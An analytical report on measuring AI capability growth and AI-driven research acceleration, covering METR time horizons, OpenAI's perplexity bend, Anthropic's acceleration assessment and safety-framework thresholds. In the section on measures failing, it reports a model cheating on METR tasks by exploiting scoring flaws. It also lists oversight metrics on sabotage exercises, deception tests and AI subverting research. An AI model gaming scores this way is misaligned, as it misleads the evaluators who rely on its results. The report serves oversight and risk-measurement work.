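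Detection was also slow. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the ECI became about 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon became about 40% faster in October 2024. The April 2026 study came two years after the first of these changes. Some delay is unavoidable because the test needs data from several models released after a change to distinguish it from chance. A government that waits for strong statistical evidence of acceleration will usually get it late.

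### Where the trend begins

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, reports that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over all models since 2019, but every 89 days over models since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year and the second by about 17.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. Models would need 3.8 more doublings to reach a working month, about 167 hours. They would get there around January 2027 at the faster rate and around February 2028 at the slower rate. A defence that takes 18 months to build, if started in February 2026, would be ready by the later date but not the earlier one.

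The later start date is probably the better guide, given Epoch AI's evidence of a real change in 2024. But a shorter period contains fewer models, so each one affects the result more. Also, someone who picks the start date after seeing the chart can often find one that gives the answer they hoped for.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report estimated a doubling time of about seven months and mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That suggestion was speculative and rested on only six data points, but later models followed the faster trend. Because METR had written the possibility down beforehand, those models were a proper test of it.

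The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of dates. In November 2026 METR reported on progress at Anthropic, including unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. With only the public models, one could instead argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, the large model Anthropic announced in spring 2026, with no other change in the rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different subsets and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data well.

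These two readings call for different plans. A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same few months. With a steeper slope, the forecast falls further behind each year. (Whether AI's own contribution to research caused the change is a separate question.)

The scale itself can cause confusion. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after the Mythos announcement, reported outside estimates that put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, whereas Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two. A reader then pointed out that the outside estimates had been converted from Anthropic's scores. The essay also notes that Anthropic had apparently calibrated its scale by setting the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which made its numbers too high. When the evidence is a single new model, an error like that can be enough to create the appearance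 of an acceleration or hide a real one.

### The bend in OpenAI's series

OpenAI's log-perplexity data for 13 models contain a much sharper bend than any of those. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight segments to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

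OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one, so the timing depends heavily on whether the acceleration is real and will last.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects this result is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, partly because there is little held-out text. He also mentions a concern that the series may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

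Changing how text is split into tokens can alter the score of an equally good model. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 900. If the file has 1,000 tokens, the log-perplexity is 0.90. If a new method splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, it is 1.00. A change like this in 2024 could not have caused a steep fall in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress, which would make the old trend look flatter and the contrast with the new one larger. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

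The choice of text is another possible source of error. If OpenAI's newer models were trained on more code, or on code more like the company's own, they would predict this text better without improving as much at everything else. Because they were varying the training data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. In their small-scale experiments, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in computing efficiency between 2019 and 2025, and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. If data matter that much at OpenAI's scale too, a test on one company's code may be quite sensitive to the training data.

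Another explanation is that the improvement is real but consists of catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. This explanation fits the flat stretch before the bend. Mowshowitz notes that the series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that improvement resumed at GPT-5.3.

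OpenAI's own account is similar. It attributes the bend mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI knows far more than anyone else about what happened, but outsiders cannot check the proportions.

Catching up seems the most likely explanation, mainly because it accounts for both halves of the curve. In that case, the steep fall in log-perplexity should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If log-perplexity keeps falling by around 0.156 a year through several more models, the explanation will look much weaker. The internal model that Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit scores lower still, which hints that the fall may be continuing, but one model isn't enough to settle the matter.

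The bend is still a concern, whatever its cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. Anyone who had planned around that idea, or around the slow trend up to 2025, had less time than they thought.

The measures also show progress speeding up at different times. Growth in the ECI and the time horizon sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's log-perplexity was nearly flat, because the gains were coming from reinforcement learning. Log-perplexity began to improve faster in 2026. An observer needs at least one measure of pretraining and one of finished models to avoid missing a change in either.

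### When a measure stops working

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. This can happen quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, went on to solve the last problem that had defeated every AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. That took about 14 months. (The two scores aren't quite comparable, since Epoch AI had corrected the set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43.)

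A saturated benchmark can mislead people. Its scores stop rising, which looks like a plateau in capabilities, and a model far better than Astra would score almost the same as Astra.

The time horizon fails less visibly, because the formula still produces a number. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and Lee reports that METR's interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the interval was too wide to tell how much of the jump was real. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, so any horizon above that is an extrapolation.

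Cheating also makes capability growth harder to measure. A model cheats when it passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs with cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than a year of progress if time horizons double every 89 days.

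It isn't obvious which figure to prefer, because a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. The most sensible course is to publish all of the figures, with the number of runs involved, and to treat the cheating as a finding in its own right. A chart with a single dot for Sol would hide that the dot's position depends mostly on how the cheating runs are scored.

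Testers can keep a measure useful for longer by requiring a higher success rate. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success, and more at 95%. Log-perplexity doesn't run out of tasks, but it has a floor, because some of what people write is impossible to predict. OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. If it were at 0.60, the avoidable error would have fallen by about half, from 0.31 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for the model at 0.76. Close to the floor, halving the avoidable error would barely change the score, and OpenAI expects small gains there to correspond to larger leaps in ability.

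Revenue has no such ceiling and is hard to fake. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put revenue growth at leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annualised 8 times in early 2026. But much of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year and made up a growing share of the total, so the figures don't necessarily mean that the models were improving faster.

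Eventually someone has to write harder tests, which is slow. Timing a single 200-hour task takes one expert five weeks of full-time work, and METR would want several experts and many tasks. At a doubling time of 89 days, a set whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon will be out of date in about six months. Testers therefore need to begin the next set while the existing one still works, or there will be a period, possibly an important one, when nobody has a reliable measurement.

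## Measuring how much AI speeds up its own development

Extending a trend line assumes that developers will keep improving their models in roughly the same way. That assumption becomes less safe as AI does more of the research, because each model can help produce the next one sooner. *AI research acceleration* is the factor by which using AI speeds up AI development.

Suppose forecasters expect a dangerous capability in 24 months at the old pace of progress, and a defence against it takes 15 months to build. If AI doubles the pace, the capability arrives after 12 months and the defence is three months late. If the pace doubles again after six months, the capability arrives after nine months. An indicator that used to give a year's warning would give six months or less.

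The pace of progress is easily confused with how productive researchers are and how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's safety policy defines a doubled pace as two years of ordinary progress in one year. As Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the policy also warns that doubling researchers' productivity "is not the same idea".

### What to record inside a company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and the effects of this shift. The paper is concerned with oversight as much as speed. People have oversight of research if they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing an AI system's code for errors. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

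The gap can grow without anyone becoming careless. Suppose a company's staff review 900 of the 1,000 code changes made each month. If AI raises the number of changes to 3,000 and the staff still review 900, the number of unreviewed changes rises from 100 to 2,100.

AI could also narrow the gap. It can take over routine work, leaving people more time for reviewing, and its detailed logs make its work easier to audit than a person's. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to measure both how AI widens the gap and how it narrows it.

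| Metric | What it shows about automation or speed | What it shows about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | What AI could soon automate, and whether safety or capability research is gaining more | Little directly |
| 2. Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether AI does better alone | Whether human checking still improves the work |
| 3. Exercises in which an AI system tries to sabotage research | Little directly | How many attempts the company's monitoring catches |
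| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Little directly | How much watching the models need |
| 5. Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | The pace of progress in methods | Little directly |
| 6. Staff surveys | Reported gains, team by team | Whether AI helps people to oversee research |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How far automation reaches into planning | How closely people check AI's part in those decisions |
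| 8. How researchers spend their time | Which tasks people have stopped doing | Hours spent on oversight |
| 9. Defects in work done by AI | Little directly | Errors that get through at each level of review |
| 10. Incidents in which AI subverts real research | Little directly | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing people | Whether enough people remain to do the checking |
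| 12. How the company divides its computing power | Whether more of it goes to running AI internally | Little directly |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Little directly |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much AI can do alone | Which actions nobody reviews |

No single metric is reliable. Headcount could fall because a company ran short of money, and computing's share of spending could rise because chips became more expensive. Combinations of metrics are more informative. For example, Chan and colleagues would be seriously concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased.

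The ninth metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, but it is among the hardest to collect because the company has to tag each piece of AI-produced work and later find out what was wrong with it. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start by tracking AI's part in decisions, researchers' time and permission lists. They recommend that governments use confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals, because how a company divides its computing power can reveal its plans.

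### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement so far comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, about 11 weeks, and published their assessment on 5 November. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included:

- benchmark scores for internal models
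- records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute (computing power) in each research area
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on running AI agents
- surveys of how much AI helped each team

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. Much of this data matches Chan and colleagues' metrics for automation and speed. The published summary includes no measure of how many AI errors get past reviewers, even though Anthropic warned investors, in a filing that Zinner quotes, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes".

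The main result is that Anthropic's index scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the statistical uncertainty. The wider range of 1.3 to 3 also allows for everything else METR was unsure about.

Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to data from newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

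METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up and was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez's podcast essay on the assessment, lists hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as the next candidates. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, because the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

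The two figures together give a rough value for AI research acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. (The true factor may be somewhat higher, since Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from AI in the earlier period.)

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go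 faster.

That second reason is fair, because a recipe for acceleration is dangerous in much the same way as the acceleration itself. It applies less to a bare number, such as the share of researchers' time spent reviewing AI's work. McCandlish also promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". On 10 November the company announced in a filing that it had met its warning threshold for a doubled pace, based on what it expected from future models, but there too it only promised further reports.

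### How well the estimate holds up

METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate.

Toby Ord raises the most serious objection to the test scores. He attributes the apparent jump at Claude Mythos to a much larger training run and, after allowing for that, finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. This is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because computing power can grow steadily over several years but reach the models in a few large steps. If AI caused 80% of that speed-up, it multiplied the pace of progress by only about 1.3.

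Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may well be right, but outsiders cannot check that evidence. Based on the public material alone, any figure from 1.4 to 2 seems reasonable.

The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks than they did. If Anthropic was catching up, its growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Using that period as the baseline would then overstate the recent speed-up, and some of the gains METR credits to AI would have come from catching up.

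Like other benchmark results, these figures cover only well-specified tasks and may exaggerate progress on messier work. The index may also miss some important gains. METR found that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, yet models had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

The assessment surprised specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and afterward said he had been seriously wrong. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. If specialists could be this wrong, a government relying on published trends probably had little chance of predicting the change.

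### Why twelve times as productive can mean twice as fast

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that this was double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the work.

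Suppose a research project takes 22 days without AI. The researcher spends 12 days writing code and analysing results, and 10 days deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, that part takes one day, but the second part still takes 10. The project then takes 11 days instead of 22, which is twice as fast.

The general formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is:

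```
overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)
```

Here f is the share of the original time spent on tasks AI does not speed up, and s is the speed-up on everything else. In the example, f is 10/22, or about 45%, and s is 12. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/f, which is 2.2.

| Change to the 22-day project | Days needed | Overall speed-up |
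|---|---|---|
| AI makes coding and analysis 6 times as fast | 12 | 1.8 |
| AI makes them 12 times as fast | 11 | 2.0 |
| AI does them instantly | 10 | 2.2 |
| AI makes them 12 times as fast, and the slow part falls from 10 days to 5 | 6 | 3.7 |

The example uses 10 days because that produces a doubling; it is not a measurement of Anthropic's work. It shows why a large change in the productivity that staff report may matter little. Going from 6 times to 12 times as productive saves one more day, while halving the slow part saves five.

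An observer should therefore pay more attention to f than to s. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that Claude matched or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was still far behind them at choosing goals. Choosing goals would belong to the slow part, along with waiting for experiments when chips are scarce. A record of how researchers spend their time, the eighth metric in Chan and colleagues' list, would show whether the slow part was shrinking, and could be a much better early warning than another productivity survey.

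The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but in practice they do more of whatever has become easier. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people now "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and find promising directions that way. Trying ten ideas instead of two can improve the choice of which experiments to run, even though it doesn't shorten any one experiment.

Staff may also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They estimated afterward that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19% (the abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*).

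The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% doesn't show how AI affects programmers now, but the mistake in self-assessment is still relevant. METR called the 12-fold figure very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered with little effort. In May 2026, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR doubts that figure as well.

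Counting output avoids relying on opinion but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is far less than eightfold, and the same bottlenecks limit how much these individual gains speed up the company as a whole.

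### Counting the work that AI leads

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work from end to end while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The share of work AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up progress. If AI took over 26% of a project and did it instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if Claude led mostly the easy pieces, or if supervising it took much time. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research could affect both the work and the score.

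The change is still strikingly fast, though hard to project. The share would reach 100% in early 2028 if it rose by 25 points every six months, but before the end of 2026 if it multiplied by 26 every six months, as it did between February and August. Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The last tasks are probably the hardest to hand over, which is a reason to expect growth to slow before then.

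OpenAI reports a milestone instead of a share. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, working under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The milestone is a weaker guide than it seems to how much work people still do. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), reported that over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. Anthropic's index has the advantage of being able to rise or fall every month, whereas a company announces a milestone once. But nobody can use the two to compare the companies, because the index measures how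 much of the work AI leads and the milestone measures the hardest kind of task that AI can do. A company whose AI reached the milestone could still score low on the index if it gave that AI little work.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. A runaway process sustains itself only if each generation of models speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement.

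Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. Each new generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next improvement takes 1.3 times as much research as the last. The following generations take 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months, so progress accelerates. If each improvement instead takes 1.7 times as much research as the last, those generations take 13.6, 15.4 and 17.5 months. AI speeds up research just as much in the second case, but progress still slows.

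Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examine this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which METR's *Notes* summarise. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems developing better successors, which then do the same. METR's figure of 1.9 is not enough to settle whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, because a single doubling is consistent with either of the two cases above.

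Under the bottleneck formula, the condition is harder to meet. In the 22-day project, AI cannot speed up research by more than 2.2 times in total while the slow part takes 10 days. After a generation or two, almost no further speedup would be possible, but improvements would keep getting harder to find. The process can therefore sustain itself only if AI keeps shortening the slow part, by making better decisions about what to try or by learning more from each experiment.

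Evidence on that point is mixed. METR found no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI may be getting faster at the parts of research that were already fast. However, his essay predates METR's assessment, and OpenAI's results are weak evidence about Anthropic.

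Counting discoveries would be a more direct test than scores or surveys, because faster research should eventually produce more of them. Cunningham and Nate Rush have assembled public series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for this purpose. METR has sorted the human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can check these records and no company can redact them, but they cover only a small part of AI research, and discoveries come well after the work that produces them.

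## Setting thresholds early and checking that they change decisions

A measured acceleration is a reason to act, but people in the middle of a product launch can usually justify not acting. An *if-then commitment* settles the question beforehand. Developers promise that if a model reaches a specified level of a dangerous capability, they will hold it back until a specified safeguard is in place.

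Safety frameworks consist largely of commitments to act if a model reaches a set threshold. In spring 2025, for example, Anthropic said it would add new security protections before release if its tests showed that a model could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company planned a similar response if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

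These rules give early warning only if someone tests for signs that a model is getting close. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels with increasingly strict safeguards. It promised to define level 4, including "warning sign evaluations", by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then had general capability thresholds for level 4 but no detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The promised early warning was therefore dropped without a breach of the policy in force.

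### How much time a threshold buys

A warning has to come well before the dangerous level, and how far before depends on how fast the capability is growing. Suppose a capability doubles every d days, the dangerous level is L, and the developer sets the warning at L/m. The time t from the warning to the dangerous level is then:

```
(L / m) × 2^(t / d) = L
          2^(t / d) = m
                  t = d × log2(m)
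```

If the warning is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, m is 4 and the capability has to double twice before it becomes dangerous. That takes 392 days at METR's doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, or 178 days at its doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024.

The developer also needs time to notice the warning and respond. The delays below are hypothetical.

| | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days |
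|---|---|---|
| From warning to dangerous level | 392 days | 178 days |
| Longest wait for the next scheduled test | −60 | −60 |
| Confirming the result | −30 | −30 |
| Deciding what to do | −30 | −30 |
| Building the safeguard | −120 | −120 |
| Time to spare | 152 days | −62 days |

At the faster rate, the safeguard is two months late. To get the 240 days it needs, the developer would have to set the warning at about 15% of the dangerous level. At the slower rate, about 43% would have been enough. A threshold that was early enough when it was set can become too late if progress speeds up.

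Some warning levels would be too high for anyone to measure. If people decided that a time horizon of a working month, about 167 hours, was dangerous, a warning set at a quarter of that would be 42 hours, but METR's longest task takes a person only about 30. Measurement error can also be larger than the safety margin. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 went up to 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate of 12. With errors that large, a model that seemed to be at a quarter of the dangerous level could already be past it.

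The formula also assumes smooth growth, but developers produce models one at a time. Suppose one model falls just short of the warning level and the next has three times its horizon. The first reading above the warning level is then about three-quarters of the dangerous level, which leaves 37 days at the faster rate instead of 178.

Someone also has to decide which growth rate to plan for. *METR Time Horizons* projected that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. That may happen, but when the potential harms are severe, wrongly planning for slow growth is a much worse mistake than wrongly planning for fast growth. It leaves a developer without safeguards when they are needed, whereas the opposite mistake only means paying for them early.

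### What developers have committed themselves to

The lead-time calculation needs a number for the warning and another for the danger, and most safety frameworks provide neither. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rates 12 developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governing the company's decisions. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard, and tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

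| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The right-hand column covers thresholds, the indicators behind them, and the amount of risk a company will accept. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining that amount. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, and no company published the probability or severity of the risk scenarios it had in mind. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final say.

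The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so much of the shortfall is avoidable.

The ratings have other limits. The researchers scored what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. A framework could also earn credit for a threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

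xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. Whether these results influenced the change is unknown, but the final version did not require xAI to respond to them.

A Californian law, SB-53, may make this worse. It lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. A company that writes a precise threshold therefore takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer one largely avoids.

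### When the reading is in dispute

Anthropic's numerical threshold for AI research is an early warning that applies when AI has doubled the pace of progress. By then, Rodriguez explains, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

Anthropic published its reading on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the models it had on 15 July. The company concluded that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic also acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI. One reason for this uncertainty was that its best task-based tests had saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, said the company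 still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before.

Most readers would have taken the public wording to mean that the factor was below two, but the private version, which METR read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that the private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

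On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings for October, saying that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

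Five days later Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. That was 118 days after the date its August assessment covered. If the pace of progress doubled, 118 days would bring as much progress as nearly eight months at the ordinary pace.

More openness would have narrowed the dispute but might not have ended it. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a reply that ETV Bharat reproduced, also said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

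A threshold can still be useful with that much uncertainty if the rule specifies in advance how to treat it. METR's overall estimate for October was about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A cautious developer could act when the top of such a range reaches 2, another when the central estimate does, and a third only when the bottom does. If the range keeps the same proportions, these developers would act at central estimates of about 1.3, 2.0 and 3.1. That choice matters far more than whether the July figure was 1.97 or 2.03, and a policy that specifies only "a factor of 2" leaves the choice to be made after the result is in.

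In August, OpenAI took the cautious approach and began to respond because it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached its threshold. The same approach seems right for Anthropic's early warning. The response is better security and monitoring, which the company would soon need anyway, so a false alarm would do little harm. A rule that stops a training run should probably require stronger evidence.

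Changing the definition can also cause disputes. The August report has a section on an updated threshold for automated AI research. A developer may have good reasons for an update, since its first threshold is unlikely to be its best. But SaferAI's researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate revision unless companies publish what they changed and why. A simple remedy is to report the result under both the old and new definitions for a while.

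Critics should be careful about how they treat a company that publishes a close call, because criticizing it more for an honest estimate of "roughly two" than its competitors for silence gives it a reason to publish less next time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

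A developer can also keep a threshold but weaken its commitment to act when the threshold is crossed. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it introduced regular risk reports but dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says it abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses Calvin's criticism and the reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

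The company's reason was competition. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Calvin, the company later said that "you can't do safety from second place". On this view, if one developer pauses alone, someone else will build the dangerous models anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and the developer that paused will lose much of its influence over how the industry behaves.

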